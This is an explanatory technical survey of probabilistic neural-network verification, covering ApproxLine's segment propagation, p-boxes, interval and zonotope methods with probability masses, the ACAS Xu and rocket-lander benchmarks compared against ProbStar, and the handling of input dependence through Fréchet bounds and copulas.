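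### ApproxLine: segments and boxes

Mirman and colleagues built these rules into a verifier called ApproxLine in 2020. They cite earlier methods that bounded probabilities for networks using different techniques. PROVEN, by Weng and colleagues, starts from linear bounds on the outputs. A method by Dvijotham and colleagues gives only upper bounds on the probability of a violation and had handled far smaller networks.

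ApproxLine deals with images that a generative model produces. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector called its encoding, and a decoder, which turns an encoding back into an image. The space of encodings is called the latent space. Decoding the points on a straight line between two encodings often gives a gradual transition between the two images. If the two images are a face and its mirror image, for example, the face appears to turn from one side to the other. The aim is to determine for how much of the line a second network, an attribute detector, classifies the decoded images in the same way, for instance as "bald".

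Boxes and zonotopes do badly here because they are convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A convex set of images that includes both ends of the path must also include their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure that does not look like a real head. The decoder may never produce that image, but the analysis must still account for the detector's output on it.

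ApproxLine therefore follows the path itself, as a chain of line segments. An affine layer maps a segment to a segment, so mapping the two endpoints is enough. A ReLU layer bends a segment wherever a neuron crosses zero. If a neuron has value a at the start of the segment and b at the end, with opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction |a|/(|a| + |b|) of the way along. ApproxLine cuts the segment at all such points. Every neuron is then either on or off throughout each piece, so the layer acts on that piece as an affine map, and mapping the endpoints is again enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced this exact method in 2019 under the name ExactLine.

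If a point is uniformly distributed on a segment and the segment is cut, the point is still uniformly distributed on each piece, and each piece's mass is proportional to its length. An affine map preserves uniformity, so ApproxLine needs to store only one number per segment, its mass. When every neuron is off along a piece, the piece shrinks to a single point and its mass becomes an atom. The general definition allows any known distribution on a segment, but the experiments use only uniform ones.

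The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. When there are too many, ApproxLine replaces some segments with boxes and merges neighbouring boxes, adding their masses. It then propagates each box through the remaining layers with interval arithmetic, without dividing the box's mass. The replacement cannot be undone, because the analysis no longer records where in the box the mass was.

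### The five-point chain

The broken line in the toy example has corners (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments have masses 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. These masses are shares of the original latent segment, and they are not proportional to the lengths on the plane. The first segment is about 2.24 long and the second is 0.5 long, yet both have mass 0.2. Recomputing the masses from the lengths at this stage would wrongly give the second segment about 0.06.

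The first coordinate is negative on part of the chain, so the ReLU cuts the first and third segments at their midpoints.

| Segment after the ReLU | Mass |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

Three of the six segments lie on the vertical axis. The first neuron's output is therefore 0 with probability 0.4, another atom.

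ApproxLine now puts the first five segments into the box [0, 1] × [2, 4.5], with mass 0.6. The last layer sends (a, b) to the two scores 0.5a + 0.5b and a − 0.25b, and the classifier chooses class 1 if the first score is larger. Interval arithmetic shows that, on this box, the first score lies in [1, 2.75] and the second in [−1.125, 0.5]. The whole box is therefore in class 1, so the lower probability of class 1 is at least 0.6.

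The remaining segment runs from (2.75, −0.125) to (2.75, 3) in the space of scores and crosses into class 2 near its end. Counting only whole elements bounds the probability of class 1 between 0.6 and 1. Because the distribution on the segment is uniform, we can cut the segment at the decision boundary, where both scores equal 2.75. The part in class 1 is 2.875/3.125 = 0.92 of the segment's length, so the probability of class 1 is exactly 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.92 = 0.968.

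Mirman and colleagues compute their final bounds by cutting the remaining segments at the decision boundary and adding up the mass of the pieces inside the event. They still count each box only as a whole, so all the undecided mass comes from boxes.

Merging all six segments instead of five would have produced the box [0, 3.5] × [2, 4.5]. This box contains points of both classes, so the probability bounds would have been the trivial 0 and 1.

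Any grouping of segments is therefore sound, and the choice of which to merge affects precision. ApproxLine's heuristic applies only to chains with more than 1,000 nodes and runs before each convolutional layer (an affine layer that applies the same small set of weights across an image). It moves along the chain, turning segments into boxes until it reaches a relatively long segment or has covered a set share of the chain. It then merges those boxes, skips a segment and starts again. Short segments have small boxes, so this tends to limit the loss of precision. If the graphics card runs out of memory, ApproxLine starts over with coarser settings. When a segment fits inside more than one box, the pseudocode adds its mass only to the first matching box, since counting it twice would push the total above 1.

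### Tests on faces and digits

The main experiment uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, at 64 × 64 pixels. The decoder has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector 24,676, almost 100,000 in total. Mirman and colleagues picked 100 pairs of photographs with matching attribute labels. For each pair, they bounded the probability that the detector classifies a random point of the latent segment the same way as the segment's start, and averaged this over the attributes. A method that ran out of memory or took longer than 60 seconds got the trivial bounds 0 and 1, whose width is 1.

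| Method | Seconds per pair | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| HZono (a fast variant of zonotopes) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sampling | 54.4 | 0.89 |
| Exact segments | 36.53 | 0.8 |
| ApproxLine | 26.06 | 0.00185 |

The widths for sampling and exact segments mostly reflect failures. Exact segments give width 0 whenever the computation finishes, so an average of 0.8 means the computation failed on about four pairs in five. A single failure would have added 0.01 to ApproxLine's average, so it must have finished every pair. ApproxLine made the problem fit in 12 gigabytes of graphics memory with almost no loss of precision.

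The comparison with sampling is less clear-cut. Sampling had to reach a width below 0.002 with 99.99% confidence, a target chosen to match ApproxLine's best result. For a probability near 0.9, that takes about 1.4 million samples by the normal approximation, and the procedure then drew a fresh set to avoid bias from stopping early. A width of 0.02 would need about a hundredth as many samples. Someone who accepts a margin of one percentage point and a small chance of error may well prefer sampling. ApproxLine's bounds are certain in exact arithmetic, but its pseudocode does not round outwards to allow for the computer's rounding errors, so the guarantee may not hold for the program's output.

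More precise zonotope analyses needed too much memory for the face networks, so Mirman and colleagues tested them on networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The paper gives two sets of sizes for the MNIST networks, and the layers listed in its appendix add up to the smaller set, with 14,512 neurons in the decoder and 4,804 in the detector. Two zonotope analyses took 0.36 seconds per pair and proved nothing, with an average width of 1. ApproxLine took 2.97 seconds and had a width of 0.14, while exact segments took 6.12 seconds and had a width of 0. When the exact method fits in memory, ApproxLine saves only about half the time and is less precise.

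The zonotope analyses treated the latent segment as a single element of mass 1, which partly explains why they failed. The experiment does not show how zonotopes would perform if the segment were first cut into many short pieces, each with its own mass.

Two smaller experiments show what a probability adds to a yes-or-no proof. One uses a photograph and its mirror image. The worst-case version of ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes keep the correct value along the whole path between the two images, and the other eight do change somewhere. The probabilistic version then measured the fraction of the path on which an attribute is correct, averaged over all attributes, for four autoencoders. The lower bounds ranged from 0.82 for a variational autoencoder with a 32-dimensional latent space to 0.90 for one adapted from CycleGAN, an image-translation model, with 64 dimensions. The upper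 and lower bounds differed by less than 0.000003, and each pair took under 50 seconds to compute. The ranking of the autoencoders is based on a single face, though.

The other experiment adds a moustache to a face by moving its encoding in a fixed direction. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, among them "bald" and "young", do not change at any point along the path. The "no beard" attribute does change, and the probability that it keeps its value is between 0.83522 and 0.83528. A worst-case analysis could report only that the proof had failed. This probability applies only to one path and two specific networks, and does not measure the share of men with moustaches whom the detector would classify correctly. Without an independent reason to trust the decoder, a low value could result from errors in either the decoder or the detector.

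### Later versions and the limit to one dimension

Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published a revised version of the work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, at a programming-languages conference in 2021. They call the verifier GenProve and present it as a tool for certifying robustness to changes such as age, hair colour and head orientation. It again offers both worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) also describes image changes in latent space, treating many kinds of change as directions there.

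The main complaint is still the amount of computation required. Hanspal (2023) notes in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* that passing a latent segment through a useful decoder takes a lot of computation, and that worst-case verification along these lines reportedly does not scale beyond small networks. On this account, replacing segments with boxes and moving to probabilities are ways around that obstacle. Singh and colleagues still judged in 2025 that analyses which propagate distributions through networks scale less well than those which propagate sets of points.

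ApproxLine also depends on a one-dimensional set of inputs. One ReLU layer with N neurons can cut a segment into at most N + 1 pieces, each with two endpoints, but it can cut a flat two-dimensional region into as many as 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 polygons, which can have many corners. For N = 1,000, the maximum is 1,001 segments or 500,501 polygons, and the number of pieces rises steeply with each further dimension. The small network already has a two-dimensional input, and an aircraft's sensor readings have more dimensions. For such inputs, the focal elements need to be shapes with volume.

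## Intervals and zonotopes with probability mass

Engineers usually know something about each input of a network separately, such as a distribution for one sensor reading and a range of plausible distributions for another. Goubault and colleagues turn each description into a list of intervals with probability masses and compare three methods of propagating these lists through a ReLU network. The methods differ in how much they record about which values occur together. On the small network, this difference matters far more than the number of intervals.

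### From a p-box to a list of intervals

A p-box, short for probability box, consists of two cumulative distribution functions, F_low and F_up, where F_low never exceeds F_up. It stands for every distribution whose function F satisfies

F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_up(x) for all x.

If the two functions coincide, the p-box contains a single distribution. If we know only that X lies in [−1, 1], then F_up jumps from 0 to 1 at −1 and F_low does so at 1. Many useful cases lie between these two, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean somewhere in [0, 1]. A smaller mean puts more probability below any point x, so F_up is the CDF for mean 0 and F_low is the CDF for mean 1. The resulting p-box also contains many non-Gaussian distributions.

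Computing with these curves directly is awkward because adding two random numbers requires a convolution. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) notes that convolutions rarely have a closed form. The usual remedy is to replace both curves with staircases by dividing the probabilities from 0 to 1 into N equal steps. Step i gives an interval of mass 1/N that begins where F_up reaches (i − 1)/N and ends where F_low reaches i/N. For the Gaussian with an uncertain mean and N = 4, this produces four overlapping intervals of mass 1/4: everything up to 0.33, [−0.67, 1], [0, 1.67], and everything from 0.67 upwards.

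To show that the list is sound, we draw a random number with distribution function F by drawing a level p uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the point where F reaches p. Suppose p falls in step i. F reaches (i − 1)/N no earlier than F_up does, because F never exceeds F_up, and it reaches i/N no later than F_low does, because F never falls below F_low. The number therefore lies in the i-th interval, and each step has probability 1/N. For the sensor reading that Adje and colleagues studied, which is uniform on [−A, A] with A unknown up to 0.2, this construction gives the four intervals of the earlier section.

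Converting a list back to a p-box can lose information. For example, suppose one list contains [0, 3] and [1, 2], and another contains [0, 2] and [1, 3], with mass 1/2 on each interval. Both lists give the same p-box because they have the same lower ends and the same upper ends. But the first list guarantees that the number lies in [1, 2] with probability at least 1/2, while the second guarantees nothing about that event.

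Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues also allow the masses to be uncertain. For example, one interval might have a mass between 0.2 and 0.5 and the only other interval a mass between 0.6 and 0.9. The masses must sum to 1, so the first can be at most 0.4 and the second at most 0.8. Their analysis tightens the ranges in this way after each affine layer. They have not implemented it yet, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer.

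### A list of intervals for each neuron

The most direct analysis keeps a list of intervals for each neuron. It applies the box rules for weights and ReLUs to each interval and leaves the interval's mass unchanged. To add two independent numbers, it adds every pair of intervals, one from each list, and multiplies their masses. Each addition makes the list longer, so the implementation merges some intervals after each operation to restore a fixed length.

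In the small network, each input has two intervals of mass 1/2: [−2, 0] and [0, 2] for x1, and [−1, 0] and [0, 1] for x2. The inputs are independent, so u = x1 − x2 has four intervals, [−2, 1], [−3, 0], [0, 3] and [−1, 2], each with mass 1/4. Merging the first two and the last two gives [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], each with mass 1/2. After the ReLU, these become [0, 1] and [0, 3]. The other neuron, v, has the same two intervals and masses.

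The last layer subtracts and adds these two outputs, which are dependent. The analysis tracks which neurons share inputs and switches to a rule that allows for every way of pairing the values. For z2 = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v), the rule gives [0, 4] and [0, 6], with mass 1/2 each. The first interval ends at 4 because ReLU(u) is at most 1 with probability at least 1/2, while ReLU(v) can be as large as 3. For z1, the rule gives [−3, 1] and [−1, 3].

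The resulting bounds are 0 to 1/2 on the probability that z1 ≤ −2 and 0 to 1 on the probability that z2 ≥ 2. The second is no better than worst-case analysis.

### A zonotope whose coefficients carry lists

A probabilistic zonotope attaches probabilities to the coefficients ε instead of to the neurons. Goubault and colleagues adapted the idea from Adje and colleagues' work on numerical programs. The analysis starts from the whole input box and pushes one zonotope through the network, exactly as in worst-case analysis, then uses the probability masses only at the end.

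For the small network the worst-case pass ended with

z1 = −ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄,
z2 = 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.75ε₃ + 0.75ε₄.

The coefficients ε₁ and ε₂ are rescaled versions of x₁ and x₂, so each gets the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1], with mass 1/2 each. The coefficients ε₃ and ε₄ represent approximation error from the ReLUs. Nothing is known about their distribution, so each gets the single interval [−1, 1] with mass 1.

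Substituting these lists gives [−2.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 2.5] for z1, and [−2, 3] and [0, 5] for z2, each with mass 1/2. The probability bounds are again 0 to 1/2 and 0 to 1. This analysis keeps the linear relations between neurons, which the interval lists discard, but it still encloses each ReLU in one parallelogram over the neuron's whole range.

### One zonotope for each input cell

The most precise of the three analyses divides the input box into cells before the first layer. Each combination of one interval per input forms a cell, and if the inputs are independent, the cell's mass is the product of the intervals' masses. The analysis converts each cell to a zonotope and propagates it through the network separately, keeping its mass unchanged. The result is a zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structure, a list whose focal elements are zonotopes. The list stays the same length from layer to layer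 because the analysis multiplies masses only at the input.

With two intervals per input, the small network has four cells of mass 1/4. Take the cell with x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [0, 1], and write x1 = 1 + ε₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. Then

v = 1.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ lies in [0, 3], so its ReLU changes nothing, and
u = 0.5 + ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ lies in [−1, 2], so its ReLU needs a parallelogram.

The slope is λ = 2/3 and the new generator has size η = 1/3, which gives

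ReLU(u) = 2/3 + (2/3)ε₁ − (1/3)ε₂ + (1/3)ε₃.

Subtracting and adding v produces

z1 = −5/6 − (1/3)ε₁ − (5/6)ε₂ + (1/3)ε₃, in [−7/3, 2/3],
z2 = 13/6 + (5/3)ε₁ + (1/6)ε₂ + (1/3)ε₃, in [0, 13/3].

The other three cells work the same way.

| Input cell (mass 1/4 each) | Range of z1 | Range of z2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 in [−2, 0], x2 in [−1, 0] | [−2/3, 1] | [−2/3, 1] |
| x1 in [−2, 0], x2 in [0, 1] | [−1, 2/3] | [−2/3, 1] |
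| x1 in [0, 2], x2 in [−1, 0] | [−2/3, 7/3] | [0, 13/3] |
| x1 in [0, 2], x2 in [0, 1] | [−7/3, 2/3] | [0, 13/3] |

Only the last cell can reach z1 ≤ −2, so that event has a probability between 0 and 0.25. The last two cells can reach z2 ≥ 2, but neither lies entirely inside the event, so its probability is between 0 and 0.5. Both upper bounds are half those of the other two analyses. Each cell needs a parallelogram for only one ReLU, and that parallelogram is smaller than either of the two needed for the whole box.

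The zonotopic list also handles several conditions at once, because the analysis can check each cell's zonotope against all of them. The bounds on the probability of "z1 ≤ −2 and z2 ≥ 2" are 0 and 0.25. Separate lists for z1 and z2 don't record how often both conditions hold.

### What a finer grid can and cannot repair

Goubault and colleagues ran all three analyses with up to 1,000 intervals per input. For uniform inputs, the exact probability of z1 ≤ −2 is 0 and that of z2 ≥ 2 is 1/4.

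| Event | Intervals per input | Interval lists | Probabilistic zonotope | Zonotopic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ −2 | 2 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] |
| z1 ≤ −2 | 10 | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.03] |
| z1 ≤ −2 | 100 | [0, 0.07] | [0, 0.26] | [0, 0.0014] |
| z1 ≤ −2 | 1,000 | [0, 0.063] | [0, 0.251] | [0, 0.000003] |
| z2 ≥ 2 | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| z2 ≥ 2 | 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.3] |
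| z2 ≥ 2 | 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0, 0.76] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| z2 ≥ 2 | 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0, 0.751] | [0.25, 0.251] |

With 1,000 intervals per input, interval lists took 2.4 seconds, the probabilistic zonotope took 1.2 seconds, and the zonotopic list, which had a million cells, took 3 seconds.

The interval lists level off because a finer grid improves the separate distributions of u and v but adds no information about how they combine. If ReLU(u) and ReLU(v) are both below 1, their sum is below 2. Each is at least 1 with probability 1/4, so z2 ≥ 2 has probability at most 1/2. The probability is at least 1/16, or 0.0625, because v ≥ 2 has that probability and ensures z2 ≥ 2 whatever u is. These limits match the last row of the table. They are the best possible for an analysis that uses only the two separate distributions, since some way of pairing u and v attains each limit.

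The approximation error from the ReLUs limits the precision of the probabilistic zonotope. The terms in ε₃ and ε₄ can add anything from −1.5 to 1.5, so the analysis can only bound z2 between 2ε₁ and 2ε₁ + 3. These bounds allow z2 ≥ 2 whenever ε₁ ≥ −1/2, which has probability 3/4, and guarantee it only when ε₁ = 1, which has probability 0. Using more intervals for ε₁ brings the probability bounds closer to [0, 0.75] but cannot make them tighter than that. The same calculation for z1 ≤ −2 gives a limit of [0, 0.25].

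Refining the zonotopic list shrinks each cell and its parallelogram. In most small cells, every ReLU is entirely on or entirely off, so the zonotope is exact. For this network, z2 ≥ 2 means x1 ≥ 1, apart from cases of probability zero. With 1,000 intervals per input, the only undecided cells are in the column that ends at x1 = 1, because their edge touches the event. That column has mass 0.001, which is the width of the published bound.

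The upper probability of 0.000003 for z1 ≤ −2 looks too low. Every cell with x1 ≥ 1 and x2 in [0.998, 1] contains points where z1 is exactly −2. There are 250 such cells, so exact arithmetic would give an upper probability of at least 0.00025. Rounding is the likely cause, since a cell whose lower end point was computed as −1.999999 would not be counted. The published bound still contains the true value, 0, but the discrepancy suggests that the implementation does not round its ranges outwards.

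The input distribution also has a large effect. With Gaussian inputs truncated to the same ranges, the zonotopic list with 1,000 intervals per input bounds the probability that z2 ≥ 2 between 0.066 and 0.067, about a quarter of the probability for uniform inputs.

### Aircraft advisories

For a larger test, Goubault and colleagues used the ACAS Xu networks, whose five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the largest of the five output scores. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate it.

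The comparison is with ProbStar, which handles Gaussian inputs by propagating constrained sets through the network and then computing how much of the Gaussian each final set contains. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues describe an exact mode that follows every possible combination of ReLU cases and an approximate mode that drops intermediate sets whose probability is below a threshold. The experiments use a threshold of 0.00001. Each input is an independent Gaussian centred in its permitted range, with the ends of the range three standard deviations from the centre.

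For property 2, Goubault and colleagues divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, giving 600,000 cells. The two angles get the most intervals because their ranges are relatively wide. For properties 3 and 4, the numbers are 5, 20, 1, 6 and 5, giving 3,000 cells. The event is that "clear of conflict" has the largest score in property 2 and the smallest in properties 3 and 4.

| Property, network | Zonotopic list | Seconds | ProbStar, approximate | Seconds | ProbStar, exact mode | Seconds |
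|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, net 1-6 | [0, 0.0200] | 46 | [0.0000028, 0.0528] | 207 | 0.0000187 | 1,424 |
| 2, net 2-2 | [0.0042, 0.0809] | 48 | [0.0195, 0.0940] | 299 | 0.0354 | 2,103 |
| 2, net 2-9 | [0, 0.0775] | 51 | [0.0003, 0.1070] | 505 | 0.0010 | 4,561 |
| 2, net 3-1 | [0.0165, 0.0879] | 44 | [0.0305, 0.0726] | 203 | 0.0445 | 1,086 |
| 2, net 3-6 | [0.0167, 0.1111] | 52 | [0.0208, 0.1069] | 452 | 0.0336 | 5,224 |
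| 2, net 3-7 | [0.00006, 0.1361] | 44 | [0.0023, 0.0750] | 331 | 0.0040 | 2,598 |
| 2, net 4-1 | [0.00001, 0.0535] | 41 | [0.0010, 0.0716] | 305 | 0.0023 | 1,871 |
| 2, net 4-7 | [0.0129, 0.1056] | 44 | [0.0208, 0.1081] | 419 | 0.0410 | 3,408 |
| 2, net 5-3 | [0, 0.0394] | 40 | [0.0000000016, 0.0326] | 140 | 0.0000000018 | 419 |
| 3, net 1-7 | [1, 1] | 0.25 | [0.9801, 0.9804] | 4.7 | 0.9769 | 3.6 |
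| 4, net 1-9 | [1, 1] | 0.2 | [0.9796, 0.9800] | 3.6 | 0.9892 | 3.6 |

On property 2, the two methods are about equally precise. The zonotopic bounds are narrower than ProbStar's approximate bounds on three of the nine networks and wider on six, and they contain the exact-mode value in every case. The zonotopic method takes roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as ProbStar.

The timings come from different machines, because the ProbStar figures are its developers' published ones. Those runs used up to eight cores on a slightly faster computer, whereas the zonotopic analysis used one core. Goubault and colleagues reran some of the ProbStar analyses on their own machine. The reruns took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as the published runs when they used four or eight cores, and 7 to 10 times as long when they used one. The table therefore probably understates the difference in speed.

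Exact mode gives much sharper answers but takes from minutes to more than an hour per network. It computes the sets exactly but still estimates the probability of each set numerically. On network 1-6, the reruns gave 0.0000156 with eight cores, 0.0000068 with four and 0.0000072 with one, while the published value is 0.0000187. The probability is certainly small, but these runs do not determine it to within a factor of two. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the zonotopic method gives guaranteed results and accepts a much wider class of input distributions.

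### Why one method reports 1 and the other 0.98

For properties 3 and 4 the intervals do not overlap, so they cannot both be valid bounds on the same number. Worst-case analysis can prove that the event happens for every input in the permitted range, in which case any distribution confined to that range must give it probability 1.

ProbStar appears to measure a slightly different probability. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the probability of a set as the share of a Gaussian's mass that satisfies the set's constraints. The Gaussian extends beyond the input range, and the definition does not divide by the share inside that range. A Gaussian variable lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. If four independent inputs vary, all of them stay in range with probability 0.9973⁴ ≈ 0.98924,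 which is the exact-mode result for property 4. The remaining 1.1% is the probability that at least one input falls outside the range.

Goubault and colleagues cut the outermost intervals at the ends of the range without changing their masses, so the total mass stays at 1. This affects their Gaussian results for the small network, where z1 ≤ −2 requires x2 to equal 1 exactly, yet the bounds with 1,000 intervals are 0.00006 to 0.00011. The lower bound can be positive only if some mass sits exactly at the end of the range, and cutting an interval that lies wholly in the tail would put it there.

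This explanation fits property 4 well but is incomplete for property 3. With five varying inputs, the box would still hold 0.9866 of the mass, more than the 0.9769 computed in exact mode. For both properties, the exact-mode value also lies outside ProbStar's approximate interval. The most likely reason is errors in the numerical estimates.

If the inputs really are Gaussian and unbounded, neither convention is quite right. The sound treatment gives the region outside the box its own mass and assumes nothing about what the network does there. For property 4, this puts the probability between 0.9892 and 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, keep the gap small by starting from a region that contains more than, for example, 99.999% of the mass. For property 2, switching conventions can change a probability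 by at most about 0.013, which is less than the width of any bound in the table.

### The rocket lander

The other benchmark is a set of networks that control a landing rocket, with nine inputs, three outputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. When the rocket is tilting to one side, the controller should not push it further that way. Properties 1 and 2 state this requirement for each direction, and the analysis bounds the probability of violating it. The published grid lists eleven numbers (7, 12, 10, 17, 9, 7, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1) although there are only nine inputs. Multiplying them gives about 1.8 million cells.

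| Property, network | Zonotopic list | Seconds | ProbStar, approximate | Seconds | ProbStar, exact mode | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, net 0 | [0, 0.0339] | 78 | [0.000000004, 0.0675] | 1,159 | 0.00000008 | 5,904 |
| 2, net 0 | [0, 0.0135] | 84 | [0, 0.1053] | 2,216 | 0 | 13,133 |
| 1, net 1 | [0, 0.0199] | 81 | [0, 0.0536] | 1,230 | 0.00000009 | 5,164 |
| 2, net 1 | [0, 0.0006] | 69 | [0, 0.0162] | 449 | 0 | 1,496 |

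The zonotopic bounds are at most half as wide as ProbStar's approximate bounds in every row, and the analysis is 6 to 26 times as fast on the published timings. But an upper bound of 0.034 is loose for an event whose probability seems to be below one in ten million. The grid limits how much tighter this bound could be. If all the intervals of an input have equal mass, each of the 1.8 million cells has a mass of about 0.00000056. A single undecided cell would then push the upper bound to seven times the exact-mode estimate for property 1 on network 0. Certifying events this rare requires much smaller cells near inputs where the network might fail.

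### The number of cells

With n intervals for each of d inputs, the analysis has n^d cells. Ten intervals per input give 100 cells for the small network, 100,000 for ACAS Xu and a billion for nine inputs. At the rocket-lander runs' speed of about 23,000 cells a second, a billion cells would take around 12 hours. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, even two intervals per pixel would give 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Many computers can share the work because the cells do not interact, but that only divides the running time by the number of computers.

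Greater precision also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. On a fine grid, the undecided cells form a layer roughly one cell thick around the boundary of the event. Doubling the number of intervals per input halves the undecided mass but multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, which is 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 512 for nine. For property 2 on network 1-6, halving the undecided mass by refining every input would increase the running time from 46 seconds to about 25 minutes, which is as long as ProbStar's published exact-mode run took.

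The uneven grids in the experiments reduce this computation by using more intervals for the inputs where they help most. Goubault and colleagues chose the number of intervals by hand, which makes the method less practical on an unfamiliar network. They also tried a simple automatic procedure that starts with a single cell and repeatedly refines the inputs to which the result seems most sensitive. For property 2 on network 1-6, with a target width of 0.05, it stopped after 112 seconds with a bound of [0, 0.0276]. It used 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5 intervals, close to the hand-made choice. The procedure still refines each input equally across the whole input space, including regions where the answer is already certain.

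## Dependence between inputs

In the previous section, each grid cell's mass was the product of its intervals' masses, which is correct only when the inputs are independent. Real inputs often depend on each other. In their 2026 seminar slides, Goubault and colleagues test networks that imitate the braking decisions of the European Train Control System. The inputs are the positions of two trains and the speed of the moving one, and in one scenario the first position must be larger than the second. If the positions were independent and had the same continuous distribution, they would violate this condition half the time.

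### The same two distributions, different answers

Let X and Y each be uniform on [0, 1], and consider the probability that X + Y > 1.5.

X and Y are each uniform on [0, 1], but the probability that X + Y > 1.5 also depends on how they are related. If they are independent, the pair is uniform on the unit square, and the event is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), which has area ½ · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1/8. If Y always equals X, the event is X > 0.75, which has probability 1/4. If Y always equals 1 − X, the sum is always 1, so the probability is 0.

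The probability that X + Y exceeds 1.5 can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 but no higher. Since Y is at most 1, the sum can exceed 1.5 only if X > 0.5, which has probability 1/2. For any small δ > 0, the sum exceeds 1.5 with probability 1/2 − δ if Y = 1.5 + δ − X when X > 0.5 + δ, and Y = X otherwise. Y is still uniform because the first rule only reverses the interval from 0.5 + δ to 1.

No coupling gives the event X + Y > 1.5 a probability of exactly 1/2. If one did, the event would coincide with X > 0.5 and, by symmetry, with Y > 0.5. Given the event, X and Y would each average 0.75, so their sum would average 1.5, which is impossible because the sum always exceeds 1.5 when the event occurs. For the event X + Y ≥ 1.5, setting δ = 0 gives exactly 1/2.

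### Fréchet bounds

For any two events A and B, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper bound holds because A and B together cannot be more likely than either alone. The lower bound holds because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) cannot exceed 1.

These inequalities also bound sums. Let F and G be the distribution functions of X and Y, and choose any x and y with x + y = z. If X ≤ x and Y ≤ y, then X + Y ≤ z. If X + Y ≤ z, then X ≤ x or Y ≤ y. Hence

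F(x) + G(y) − 1 ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ F(x) + G(y),

and the analyst can choose the x and y that give the tightest bounds. With x = 0.5, y = 1 and uniform variables, the lower bound is 1/2, which is the limit found above.

Kolmogorov asked for the best bounds of this kind, and Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found them in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, prove that the lower bound cannot be improved for any F and G, even when no joint distribution attains it. They also correct papers written after 1982 that confused a bound that cannot be improved with one that is attained. The worst joint distribution generally changes with z, so a single one need not come close to the bounds at every z.

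Interval lists use this rule when the dependence is unknown. Goubault and colleagues report its effect on the small network:

| Inputs | P(z1 ≤ −2) | P(z2 ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| independent | [0, 0.01] | [0, 0.2] |
| unknown dependence | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.59] |

The slide does not name the input distributions, but the figures for independent inputs fit the truncated Gaussians and not the uniform inputs.

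All of this widening is lost precision, because z2 ≥ 2 depends only on x1, and z1 ≤ −2 has probability 0 for any continuous distribution of x2. An analysis with interval lists cannot use either fact. It allows for the worst pairing of x1 and x2 when computing u and again when computing v, and then for the worst pairing of the two ReLU outputs, even though there may be no single input distribution that produces all three.

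The probabilities of other events depend on how the inputs are related. For example, z1 ≤ −1 and z2 ≥ 2 both hold exactly when x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 1/2. If each input is uniformly distributed, each condition on the inputs has probability 1/4. The probability that both hold is 1/16 if the inputs are independent, and can be anything from 0 to 1/4 if their dependence is unknown.

### Copulas and the mass of a cell

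An analyst who knows something about the dependence can describe it with a copula, which is the joint cumulative distribution function of variables that are each uniform on [0, 1]. For two variables it is a function C on the unit square with C(a, 0) = C(0, a) = 0 and C(a, 1) = C(1, a) = a, such that

C(a₂, b₂) − C(a₁, b₂) − C(a₂, b₁) + C(a₁, b₁) ≥ 0

whenever a₁ ≤ a₂ and b₁ ≤ b₂. The left side is the probability of the rectangle [a₁, a₂] × [b₁, b₂].

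Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that every joint distribution function H with marginals F and G has the form

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

for some copula C. Conversely, any copula combined with any two distribution functions gives a joint distribution. If F and G are continuous, there is only one such C. Otherwise H determines C only at the levels that F and G actually take, an exception that causes trouble at ReLU layers.

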